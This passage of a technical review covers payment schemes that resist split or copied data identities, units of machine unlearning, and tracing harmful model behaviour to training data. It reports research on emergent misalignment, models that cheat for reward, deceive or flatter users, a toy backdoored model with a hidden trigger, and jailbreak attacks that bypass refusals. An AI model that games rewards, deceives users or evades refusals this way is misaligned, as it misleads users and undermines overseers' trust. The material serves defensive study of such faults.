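Clusters removed the gain from copying, and worked equally well when the copier altered the copies slightly. Only clusters based on true ownership removed the gain from pure splits. The formula for owners whose data are all necessary predicts a gain of 2.4 when one of eight owners uses three names. The smaller gain of 1.60 is plausible, since these owners held similar data and none was indispensable.

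Similarity can't undo a pure split, because the owner's three accounts hold different examples and nothing links them. In the experiments, accounts linked by matching items were grouped into one player, and an account with no matches was its own player, so one owner with three unlinked accounts still counted as three players. Source identifiers didn't link the accounts either, because each example had its own source.

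Clustering with a loose similarity threshold can be worse than not clustering. Burnat and Davidson used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. When they linked every pair above 0.85, the gain from pure splitting rose to 1.84. The threshold had put unrelated owners in the same clusters, and the scheme divided each cluster's money equally among its names, so an owner with three names received three shares.

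They then tested the copying attack with slightly altered copies, adding errors to perfect ownership information. Missing 40% of the true links raised the gain to only 1.13, while falsely linking 40% of the unrelated pairs raised it to 2.46, well above the 1.71 under plain Shapley payments. With 20% false links, dividing the money by items instead of names reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38.

### Thresholds that work for images and fail for text

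The right threshold also depends on the kind of data. Burnat and Davidson repeated the copying test with CIFAR-10 images and with news stories, using four owners with 50 examples each. For the images, thresholds of 0.90 and above brought the gain to 1.00. For the news stories, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but those of 0.95 and above failed. On film reviews, the gain was 1.01 at a threshold of 0.90, but at 0.95 it was 1.92, about the same as with no clusters.

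Burnat and Davidson made near-copies by adding a fixed amount of random noise to each embedding. The image embeddings were about 28 times as long as the text embeddings, so the noise hardly changed their direction, and an image and its near-copy had a similarity of about 0.9998. For text, the similarity was about 0.92, so a threshold of 0.95 treated the copies as different items. A real paraphrase may change an embedding much more than this noise does, so these thresholds are no guide to what would catch a publisher who rewrites articles with a language model.

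They propose choosing the threshold before deployment, between a lower limit at which chains of links rarely join different owners and an upper limit at which most near-copies still match. They calibrated this procedure on the film reviews, then used it on a new set of images, where it predicted that thresholds of 0.78 and above would work. The gain was 1.70 at 0.75 and 1.00 from 0.80 upwards. But copying gained nothing on those images under plain Shapley payments either, so the test shows that the procedure avoided harmful merging, not that it can stop an attack. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is also weak, since the gain under plain Shapley payments was only 1.07.

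A larger test on news stories had eight owners with 100 examples each. With plain Shapley payments, the gain was 3.30 for copying and 3.96 for splitting. Clustering with a threshold of 0.90 or below reduced the gain from copying to 0.99. This was a single run that took more than two hours, and the matching run on images didn't finish within four hours. None of the tests trained a language model.

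### Combining clusters with the faithful group Shapley value

The faithful group Shapley value removes the reward for splitting in a different way, by adding up the values of an owner's individual items. In the translation example, if the English and French texts count as two items, Clara gets 2/3 whether she uses one name or two, so she has no reason to create a second company. However, David gets only 1/3 even when she is honest.

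The faithful value doesn't prevent copying, because each copy counts as another item. Clara's three pages about the bridge earn 3/4 in total under any grouping. Lee and colleagues treat copying as a separate attack on the values of individual items.

Burnat and Davidson suggest using both methods. A scheme would merge copies into clusters, compute each cluster's Shapley value, and then add up the values of the clusters each owner holds. Clara's English and French texts would remain two clusters worth 1/3 each, however many companies she registers. All the pages about the bridge would form one cluster, and its payment would depend on the division rule.

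Burnat and Davidson report no test of the combination. It needs a separate value for every distinct item, and their experiments had only a handful of players. Most documents in a web corpus would remain separate clusters after merging, so the scheme would need far more computing than one that scores whole publishers. They acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the mechanism works at that scale.

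### The identity and provenance evidence a scheme needs

Similarity alone can't determine who should be paid. If two accounts submit the same page, one person may control both, or two people may have submitted it independently, and a scheme that has only the pages and account names can't distinguish these cases. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a similar problem in deciding how much to trust many AI agents that agree, since identical reports can come from independent observers and very different reports can be reworkings of a single observation.

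A payment scheme therefore needs separate evidence about ownership. Burnat and Davidson list links between accounts, patterns of behaviour, licence records and banks' identity checks. For publishers, the scheme could require a verified legal entity behind every account and combine companies with the same controlling owner before computing anything. This would have fixed the problem of pure splits in their experiments, where clusters based on true ownership brought the gain to 1.00, but owners would give up some privacy.

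*Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) describes a similar conflict in a setting where participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In its example with 20 honest participants, one false identity whose work barely passes the quality check receives 3.3% of the rewards under the standard system and 4.8% under a more private version.

Evidence that owners supply about themselves is worth little unless someone verifies it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined reviews of AI agents on public blockchains. Some reviews included a proof of payment, which reviewers could fill in with anything. On one blockchain, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the reviews with a proof as coming from false identities, the same rate as for reviews with no evidence. A form on which publishers declare their own sources and owners would probably have the same weakness.

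Charging a fee for each account limits splitting but doesn't prevent it. If Clara and David share $1 million and both are necessary, Clara gains about $167,000 by adding a second account, about $11,000 by adding a ninth and about $9,000 by adding a tenth. A fee of $10,000 per account would stop her at nine. A fee high enough to deter the second account would exclude almost every small owner.

For copies, the scheme also needs contracts or licences that show who has the right to be paid, as with the news agency. Where trustworthy records show which text came from which, Burnat and Davidson point to the Priority-Aware Shapley Value, a 2026 proposal that uses the order of derivation and credits originals and derived works separately.

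A scheme that can't verify owners should avoid payment formulas that depend on the number of names. In the experiments, paying the same amount for each example gave owners no gain from splitting their data but did reward copying it. A flat rate per thousand tokens of distinct text, paid after merging copies, would address both splitting and copying. The scheme would still need to decide who owns each merged text, and owners could still earn more by padding their articles.

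## Matching the unit to what must be unlearned

Some people want their data removed from a model rather than payment for it. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the rest. The reference point is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model for every request would take too much computing, so most methods train the finished model a little further to try to bring it close to the model that retraining would produce.

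The reference point depends on the forget set, so a badly chosen forget set also gives engineers the wrong target. Unlearning requests may cover a person's personal data, a website that its publisher withdraws, or a topic that a regulator objects to, such as making pathogens. In each case, the model may have learned the unwanted content from documents that the request doesn't mention.

### What the law asks developers to erase

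In European data-protection law, the right to erasure applies to information about a person, not to documents. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, under certain conditions, the erasure of "personal data concerning him or her", with exceptions that include one for freedom of expression and information. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a sentence can count even if it doesn't give a name.

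Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, interpret such laws as giving people a right to have both their data and its influence removed from a trained model. But Article 17 mentions only the data. Whether it applies to the model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data, and in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised national regulators to decide that case by case.

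California's privacy law gives consumers a narrower right to have a business delete personal information it collected from them, so pages taken from other people's websites may not be covered. A publishing company has no right of erasure under the GDPR, which protects living people. Its request rests on copyright or a contract, and the natural unit is the work or the website.

### One person in 40 documents

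Suppose a physics teacher, Nora Blom, asks a developer to erase her data. The training set mentions her in 40 documents on 12 websites. A running club has 14 lists of race results, her school has 9 pages, a local newspaper has 8 articles, and nine other sites have one document each. She is most concerned about a newspaper article on her illness that four of the nine other sites reprinted. The 12 sites hold 6,000 documents, including 1,500 from the newspaper.

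| What engineers delete | Documents that still mention her | Other text lost |
|---|---|---|
| The article | 39 | The rest of the article |
| The article and its reprints | 35 | The same text |
| The newspaper's website | 32 | 1,492 articles about other things |
| All 12 websites | 0 | 5,960 documents about other things |
| Every document that a search for her name finds | 4 | 5 documents about a namesake, and the rest of the 36 that mention her |
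| Only the passages about her | 0 | Almost nothing |

Deleting only the article would probably change nothing while the reprints remain. Deleting the article and its reprints as one unit would still leave two school pages that mention her sick leave in different words. If the newspaper withdraws its whole website, the developer loses 1,492 unrelated articles and still has the reprints.

A search for Nora Blom's name misses four pages that call her "the head of physics" and also matches another person with the same name. Deleting a list of race results that includes her removes every other runner on it. Removing only the passages about her fits the legal definition best, but someone has to find them all. Even that removes too much if she objects only to the mention of her illness and wants people to find her race results.

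How widely her data is spread also affects exact methods. A design called SISA divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only the models whose shards held the deleted data. With 20 shards filled at random, Nora's 40 documents would fall in about 17 of them. If each website stayed within one shard, her documents would fall in at most 12.

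### Four levels of forgetting

Recent work defines the unit of forgetting at four levels.

| Level | What the model should forget | What it should keep | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | One recorded detail of one person, such as a birth date | The rest of that person's profile | AMU-Bench |
| Instance | A particular statement or fact | Other facts, including those about the same person | FAME, divided by topic |
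| Entity | Everything about one person | Other people | TOFU; FAME, divided by person |
| Domain | A whole subject | Other subjects | Harry Potter books; WMDP, on dangerous knowledge |

Researchers don't use these names consistently. TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) treats it as a test of instance-level forgetting, while *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra et al., 2025) says that it supports only the entity level. TOFU's smallest forget set contains everything about two authors, so *FAME*'s description fits better.

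Xu and colleagues also distinguish two forget sets for the same request. The real forget set contains the matching examples in the training data. The ideal forget set also includes paraphrases of those examples and statements that follow from them, even if these weren't in the training data. Retraining without the real set remains the most practical reference point, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will fail on every paraphrase.

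### Forgetting people, facts and subjects

Savelli and colleagues ran separate experiments on unlearning whole people and unlearning single facts, using the same kind of data. They invented 1,000 actors and directors in five languages, with 20 facts about each, and trained two small Llama models on questions and answers about them. When the forget set contained single facts, the model had to keep other facts about the same people. The table shows how closely the models' answers on the forget set matched the true ones, where 100 is a perfect match. A retrained model scores about 30 because it repeats the question's wording and then invents an answer.

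| Model or method | 1B model, people | 1B model, facts | 3B model, people | 3B model, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.5 | 79.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 29.2 | 31.3 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| Train the model to answer "I don't know" | 0.1 | 65.4 | 32.4 | 39.5 |
| Worsen answers on the forget set, hold other answers steady | 38.1 | 64.6 | 40.8 | 40.4 |
| Worsen answers on the forget set, keep training on the rest | 63.8 | 77.2 | 40.4 | 39.2 |

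On the one-billion-parameter model, all three methods removed much less when the unit was a fact. The gap was largest for "I don't know", probably because the model can refuse whenever it sees a person's name if everything about that person must be removed, but not if most of it must be kept. On the three-billion-parameter model, the gap disappeared for the other two methods, so single facts aren't always harder to remove.

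The same requirement applies to attribute-level forgetting in models that also process images. *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds AMU-Bench from invented profiles, each with a picture. The unit is one attribute of one profile. Numbers such as birth dates and salaries were the easiest to suppress. After unlearning by four standard methods, models still filled in the missing number 0.33% of the time, compared with 15% for short text and 20% for longer descriptions. But one wrong digit makes a number wrong, so a slight disturbance can look like forgetting.

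Lin and colleagues conclude that preserving other facts about the same person is harder than preserving facts about other people. Their results on one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, mostly support this. After unlearning with their own method, fill-in accuracy was 40% to 46% on other facts about the same person and 55% on facts about other people. But on Qwen2.5-VL-3B the order was reversed in all 15 comparisons of fill-in accuracy. The main results also omit scores from before unlearning, so they can't show how much of each gap the unlearning caused.

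When a model must unlearn a whole subject, no list of documents is complete, and the choice of forget set can matter more than the choice of method. Xu and colleagues have the model write its own forget set. To unlearn a domain, the model lists relevant people or concepts and writes texts about them. Engineers then use prompts designed to get around its refusals and keep the question-and-answer pairs it seems to have memorised. To unlearn a single statement, the model rewrites it in many ways.

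Xu and colleagues tested several forget sets on WMDP's multiple-choice biosecurity questions, using one unlearning method, RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set. The model answered 71.1% correctly before unlearning. Accuracy fell to 26.5% with the model's own texts and 28.4% with the official forget set, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. A set built from keywords left it at 70.4%. Textbook-style texts lowered it to 33.0%, but also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 45.0%. On cybersecurity, the official set worked slightly better than the model's own texts, which they attribute to the model's weaker knowledge of that subject.

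The Harry Potter results were much worse. The retrained model scored 74.5 on retained knowledge, and the best unlearned model scored 20.8. A method that removed all knowledge of the books also brought the score on retained knowledge to 0.

### When the data to forget resemble the data to keep

A hospital's records all have the same columns, so when a patient asks for deletion, the retain set still contains many similar records. In *When Retain Constraints Conflict*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied this with language models that read such records as text. They divided the training records into ten k-means clusters, then used a cluster close to the other data as a high-overlap forget set and an isolated cluster as a low-overlap forget set.

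For each forget set, they retrained a model without it, then ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. The table shows the gap between the attack's score after unlearning and its score on the retrained model, for a set of census records on income. A smaller gap is better.

| Method | 3B model, high overlap | 3B model, low overlap | 7B model, high overlap | 7B model, low overlap |
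|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.315 | 0.469 | 0.596 | 0.477 |
| NPO | 0.329 | 0.483 | 0.697 | 0.344 |
| SimNPO | 0.319 | 0.121 | 0.600 | 0.404 |
| RMU | 0.145 | 0.042 | 0.504 | 0.016 |
| CAU | 0.092 | 0.285 | 0.241 | 0.033 |

The four standard methods came closer to retraining at low overlap in six of eight comparisons. Liu and colleagues explain the difficulty at high overlap as a conflict between instructions, because the method has to change how the model treats a deleted record without changing how it treats almost identical retained records.

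Their method, CAU, relaxes the second instruction for the records that cause the conflict. It measures how many standard deviations each retained record lies from the forget set's average in each column and combines the results into one distance. It then excludes retained records within a chosen distance from the part of training that preserves behaviour. CAU did best at high overlap on both models, but RMU beat it at low overlap.

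The clusters may also differ in size or difficulty, so overlap may not explain the whole difference. Another CAU result, a test accuracy of 99.6% on eye-disease data, looks like an error because the retrained model's accuracy is 66.7%.

Overlap between patients also changes what counts as successful unlearning. If the training data still includes a thousand similar patients, a model retrained without one patient's data will predict that patient's outcome almost as well as before. An engineer who forces the model to fail on that patient makes it less like the retrained model, which is the standard for unlearning.

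### Attribution as a guide and as an objective

Attribution can help find the forget set. Ranking the training documents by influence on the model's answers to questions about Nora's illness may uncover a page that never names her, such as a notice that the head of physics would be away until June. But influence doesn't determine what the law covers. A page that gives her address is personal data even if its score is 0, while a general article on her illness may score highly and contain nothing about her. The safest list includes every document that contains her data, plus those that a search by influence finds and a person confirms.

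Lu and colleagues use attribution as the objective instead. They argue that methods which raise the loss on the forget set reward gibberish, because nonsense makes the true answer as unlikely as possible. Their method, DareU, tries to make the model's answers impossible to trace to the person or company that withdrew its data. The unit is the data owner, and the ideal score is 0 for every answer. The method has two stages:

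1. **Train a classifier.** A small language model learns to predict which owner's dataset a piece of text came from. The probability it gives to an owner serves as the attribution score.
2. **Retrain by reward.** The main model answers questions from the forget set and earns more when the classifier gives the withdrawn owner a low probability. A penalty keeps its answers on the retain set close to the original ones.

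In one example from TOFU, the original model's answer scored 0.9998, a retrained model's wrong but fluent answer scored 0.006, and a broken model's string of repeated words scored 0.28. The objective therefore favoured the fluent answer, which had the lowest score, whereas minimising the likelihood of the true answer favoured the repeated words.

DareU had the best overall balance between forgetting and retention in both of its main tests. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, overlap with the true answers on the forget set fell from 0.908 to 0.407, close to the retrained model's 0.381. On abstracts of scientific papers, it fell only from 0.825 to 0.456, far above the retrained model's 0.172. The "owners" of the abstracts were 20 subject categories, so this test was closer to forgetting a domain than to a publisher withdrawing its data.

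Like a search for supporting text, the classifier measures how closely an output resembles the data, not whether the data caused it. The score also can't distinguish forgetting from collapse, since a model ruined by gradient ascent scored 0.013, lower than DareU's 0.324. Lu and colleagues warn that a low score may not guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

### How the wrong unit lets a test pass

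Suppose the forget set contains only the newspaper's article about Nora's illness. A model retrained without it still learns about her illness from the reprints, so it behaves like the original model. An engineer who leaves the original model unchanged will therefore pass any test that compares it with the retrained one. This result is correct for that forget set, but it doesn't help Nora.

A test can also be too narrow in its wording. Xu and colleagues measured forget quality on TOFU's smallest forget set. Forget quality is high when a statistical test can't distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one. Adding paraphrases to the forget set raised one method's forget quality from 0.08 to 0.92 without changing the model's other abilities. But with only 40 questions, the statistical test can easily miss a real difference.

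How much a model appears to have forgotten also depends on the form of the question. After Lin and colleagues applied their method to short-text attributes in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model filled in none of the blanks correctly, but its free-form answers still had an overlap of 0.56 with the true ones. The method alters the model's activations at run time and leaves its parameters unchanged, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may reflect suppression rather than erasure.

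Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs are different goals. Removing all 40 documents wouldn't stop a model from repeating what a user pastes into a prompt about Nora, and a model trained to refuse questions about her would still hold what it had learned. In Savelli and colleagues' test on whole people, the smaller model that learned to say "I don't know" gave almost no correct answers, but a membership inference attack still scored 0.911, compared with 0.499 for the retrained model, where 0.5 is guessing. The refusals could also reveal whom the developer had agreed to forget, since the retrained model gave wrong answers instead of refusing.

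Suppression may be enough for a regulator who wants a model to stop giving instructions for making pathogens, if users can't easily get around it. It is a poor response to a demand to erase personal data, because the model still holds the data.

Before trusting an unlearning test, an engineer can run it on the original model. If the original passes, the forget set is too small or the questions are too easy. The engineer should then look for other sources of the same information, reword the questions and ask them in other languages, and test what the model still knows about the same person and about other people.

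## Tracing harmful behaviour to training data

Unlearning starts with data that someone wants removed, whereas safety investigators usually start with a model that flatters its users, deceives them or helps with harmful requests, and must find the training data that caused this. Searching for similar text may turn up nothing, because the responsible examples can look quite unlike the behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

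The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave broadly. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first demonstration, from 2025, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security holes. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects other than programming. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models whose insecure examples included a harmless educational reason for the insecure code.

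*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on bad medical advice has a similar effect, as does training on episodes in which a model cheats to earn its reward. One explanation it reports is that a model picks up a harmful persona in earlier training, and the bad examples strengthen it. If so, many different bad examples teach the same thing and can substitute for one another, much as copies of a fact do.

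### Single pieces of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues scored single examples. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education. They asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another language model rate every answer from 0 to 9. Answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Fewer than 5% of the original model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 45% after training on the career advice.

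The target's gradient combined many answers, giving opposite signs to those the judge rated above and below the average for their question. This cancelled out what all the answers had in common, such as being in English or giving advice.

The next experiment removed a fifth of the training data and retrained the model 12 times, varying the seed and the data order. Removing a random fifth hardly changed the misalignment rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Keeping the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

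Training on small subsets showed clearer differences between examples. The most influential 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size produced 20%. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths by score, the top tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the bottom tenth about 20 points lower. The rate mostly fell from one tenth to the next, so the scores were informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at the ends.

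Examples with blatant errors tended to have the highest influence scores. One of the top examples told a paralegal who wanted to learn programming to get a certificate in typewriting, while one of the lowest-scoring examples recommended a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But selecting data by a language model's ratings of the advice on wrongness, overconfidence and three other qualities changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did.

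The rankings also depend on the model. Scores from different seeds of one model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own. An investigator who scores examples on a smaller proxy model may therefore remove the wrong ones.

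### A direction in the model as the target

Scoring examples against one bad answer has another weakness, which is that the ranking may favour text with the same wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can find a direction v along which the activations move when the model shows a trait such as malice or sycophancy. The target for a test text x is then

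$$T(\theta) = v \cdot a(x;\theta),$$

where a(x; θ) is the list of activations at one layer. This measures how strongly the trait is present, and the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

They also derive two shortcuts that need no gradients. The Vector Filter scores a training example by v · a, using the activations on the example itself. Projection Difference subtracts the score of the answer the model would have given before training, because training on an example changes the model little if it already behaves that way. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and about 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

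To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained biased opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. For malice in the Qwen model, Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The shortcuts did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, but the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics errors, which contain nothing openly malicious.

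The methods ranked differently for sycophancy. In the Qwen model, Concept Influence and Projection Difference both outperformed influence functions on every dataset, and Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so an example's effect depended on how far it went beyond the model's usual answers.

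Training examples can also be scored in groups. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content, and all the training examples that activate a feature form a group. For a test question about revenge, influence functions gave the most credit to features for legal terms, tax relief and food, whereas Concept Influence picked out features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing groups by their Concept Influence scores also changed the retrained model's malice more than removing groups by their influence-function scores.

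These groups are broad, though. In the opinions dataset, the top 20% of features by Concept Influence covered 70% of the training examples. Only half the dataset was bad, so removing those groups would also delete at least two-fifths of the harmless examples. The experiment compared ways of scoring groups, so it doesn't show that groups are better than single examples.

The nearest test of deception used a toy model with 33 million parameters, trained to write hostile text only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Kowal and colleagues looked for features that had emerged only after this training, without using knowledge of the trigger, and then ranked the training data by influence on those features. The ranking found the responsible examples with an average precision of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This shows that attribution can find a planted backdoor, which is much easier than explaining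 why a large model misleads people in ordinary conversation.

### Clusters that revealed mislabelled preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a naturally occurring fault in OLMo 2, an open model whose developer publishes its training data. The last stage of training used 378,341 preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt, to make the model favour the accepted answer over the rejected one. The developers had collected the answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to choose the better answer in each pair.

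The method represents each training pair by the model's activations on the accepted answer minus its activations on the rejected one. It represents each test prompt by the activations on the answer given after this stage of training minus those on the answer given before it. Xiao and Aranguri compared each sampled test prompt with each sampled training pair, then used the results to cluster both the prompts and the pairs. A cluster therefore links a change in behaviour to the training pairs that push the model in the same direction.

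Some clusters were harmless, such as one for bold headings and one for longer replies to greetings. Another linked harmful requests to training pairs with swapped labels, where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. This cluster led to a fault that ordinary safety tests miss. The 7B model almost always refused a harmful request alone, but complied 7.6% of the time when the same request ended with an innocent instruction, such as a word limit.

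To fix this, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the change in activations over 150 such prompts, ranked all training pairs by similarity to that average, and retrained. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers to 2.9%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs cut it to 1.7%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 72.5% to 68.2%.

The researchers then tried the source model as the unit. Using one version of the ranking, they identified the four models most over-represented near the top and removed every pair that contained an answer from any of them. Harmful answers fell to 1.2%, the best result in the study, and mathematics accuracy didn't drop. But those four models had written the accepted answers in about 92,600 pairs, so this removed at least three times as much data as the filter on single pairs. Only 1,130 of those 92,600 pairs were among the 3,000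 most suspect. The researchers also didn't test removing the same amount of data at random.

The margins of error reflect differences between test prompts, not between training runs, and random changes to the data moved the rate considerably. Removing 12,000 random pairs raised it to 8.2%, while swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered it to 5.0%. Cuts to 2% or 3% are still convincing, but a one-point gap between two methods means little.

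### Safety loss from data that looks harmless

Reddy and colleagues looked for the causes of a more general loss of safety. They compressed each training example's gradient, using only the last four blocks of the network to save time, and measured its similarity to the gradients of unsafe answers.

Their first experiment tested the method on emergent misalignment. It scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code against harmful answers from the misaligned model. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model (chance is 50%). Before the models were trained on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, so the method could barely link that code to the harmful answers at that stage. The experiment involved no retraining,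 so it shows that the gradients point in similar directions, not that removing the examples would reduce misalignment.

The second experiment did include retraining. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning collection, against 43,469 unsafe answers. They removed the top 20% and trained three small models on the rest. They then measured safety with an automated attack that adds text to a harmful request to get around a model's refusals. The attack's success rate against Qwen 3 1.7B was 47.7% with the full data, 37.0% with the top-scoring 20% removed, and 52.0% with a random 20% removed. The corresponding rates were 38.0%, 30.3% and 40.0% for Llama 3.2 1B, and 48.3%, 41.3% and 48.0% for OLMo 2 1B. Results on general tests mostly stayed close to those with the full data.

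Removing more data didn't keep helping. With 40% removed, the success rate for the Llama model was 39.0%, slightly worse than with no removal. By then, the filter may have been deleting examples that support safety. Even at 20% removal, it deleted 39% of WildJailbreak, a collection that includes refusals of harmful requests. This resembles DATE-LM, where attribution methods mistook refusals for unsafe examples.

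The filter removed 7.9% of one mathematics collection and 19.4% of a similar one, while a language model that judged the text removed 15.4% and 15.6%. Failed attempts to run a program, short word problems and simple coding tasks were unusually common among the removed examples. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a habit of immediate compliance, but stress that this is only a pattern. Testing the idea would require removing only one of these kinds of example and retraining.

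### Persona features in pretraining text

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona that already exists, that persona may come from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for the documents that most strongly activate persona features. They first strengthened the features inside four models to check that this could cause misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, nine of 29 candidate features produced misaligned but coherent answers. The strongest, which they call "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", gave a misalignment rate of up to 62%, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad data.

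The unit is the web document, matched to 23 features across four models. The developers of these models have not published their pretraining data, so the documents come from a public collection sorted into 24 topics. A document that strongly activates a feature may never have been in any of the models' training sets. The test is therefore to fine-tune a model on the retrieved documents and see whether it becomes misaligned, since removing them from the original training data is impossible.

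According to Reddy and colleagues, that test suggested that question-and-answer structure or phrasing typical of a language model was important for turning the features into misaligned behaviour. Grouping pretraining text only by topic could miss these differences in form, just as topic clusters can hide the difference between tutorials and news. The experiment can show that some documents can produce the behaviour, but not that they did so in Gemma.

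### Is the harm concentrated or spread out?

These studies support two opposing views about the right unit. If the harmful behaviour comes from examples spread throughout a dataset, the right unit to remove is the dataset or a large group within it, and scores for single examples are mostly noise. If a few examples cause much of the harm, a group score dilutes their effect with that of the harmless data around them.

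Results on the bad-advice datasets support the first view for deciding what to remove. Training on a random 5% of the career advice, about 295 examples, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all 5,900. The most influential fifth had a stronger effect than the rest, but the model was still misaligned 40% of the time without it. A few examples can be enough to cause a behaviour without being necessary for it, because other examples can cause it too. A developer who finds such a dataset in the training mixture should therefore remove all of it.

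Evidence from large mixed datasets favours the second view. Reddy and colleagues cite an earlier study by He and colleagues in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen by their gradients, raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The 30,000 pairs that Xiao and Aranguri removed from OLMo 2's data made up only 8% of it. In their best source-model test, InternLM-2.5-20B was the most over-represented source model, but only 1.4% of its accepted answers were among the 3,000 most suspect pairs, compared with 0.8% for all models. An average over that source would therefore mostly describe the other 98.6% of its answers.

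The share of bad data in a group largely explains the disagreement. The group is the better unit when nearly all its examples are bad, and the individual example is better when few are. A group defined by the fault itself is a useful unit between the two. For example, "harmful requests where the accepted answer complies" spans all 20 source models, excludes their good answers, and gives the developer a rule to apply to the next dataset.

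Dilution is worst in website-level audits of pretraining data. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small and nearly constant number of bad documents can compromise language models even as training sets grow. An audit that skips websites with less than, say, 1% bad text would therefore miss more as corpora get larger. A hundred bad pages on a forum of 100,000 pages make up only 0.1% of it, and if those pages are on a hundred different websites, no site will stand out. Auditors should first look at the most suspect documents across the whole corpus, then check whether they share a site, an author or a template.

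### When a content filter does as well

Attribution is worth doing only if it works better than a text-based filter. The table gives the rate of bad behaviour after retraining, in per cent. This is the share of misaligned answers for the advice, the share of harmful answers for the preference pairs and, for Tulu 3, the success rate of attacks on a Llama model.

| Data and amount removed | Nothing removed | Random | Content filter | Attribution |
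|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice, 20% | 45 | about 45 | about 45 | 40 |
| Preference pairs, 3,000 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 5.1 (probe), 3.8 (gradients) |
| Preference pairs, 30,000 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 (probe), 5.8 (gradients) |
| Tulu 3, 10%, 1B model | 38.0 | not tested | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| Tulu 3, 20%, 1B model | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Tulu 3, 20%, 8B model | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The content filter did at least as well on the 3,000 preference pairs, where the fault is easy to read in the text. On a tenth of Tulu 3, the small gap between the filters is within the variation between seeds. In both cases there was probably enough openly bad text to fill the quota. With a larger quota, the content filter ran out of such text on Tulu 3 and started to remove useful data. It could not separate good examples from bad ones in the career advice, because every example was bad.

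Paulo and colleagues tested that explanation by mixing bad career advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe text, separated the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for influence. Filtering with either method changed the misalignment rate by about the same amount. Influence had a slightly larger effect even though it removed fewer bad examples, because the ones it removed contributed more to misalignment.

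Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking all 378,341 pairs costs about $30 with their probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with a language model as judge. On a real collection of conversations, 2% to 3% of them toxic, Kowal and colleagues got their best result from the Vector Filter. Qwen2-7B trained on the 5% that the filter scored as safest followed instructions as well as when trained on everything, and its malice score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

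### From the training stage down to the example

As in debugging, an investigator can narrow the search in steps, starting with units that take few training runs to test.

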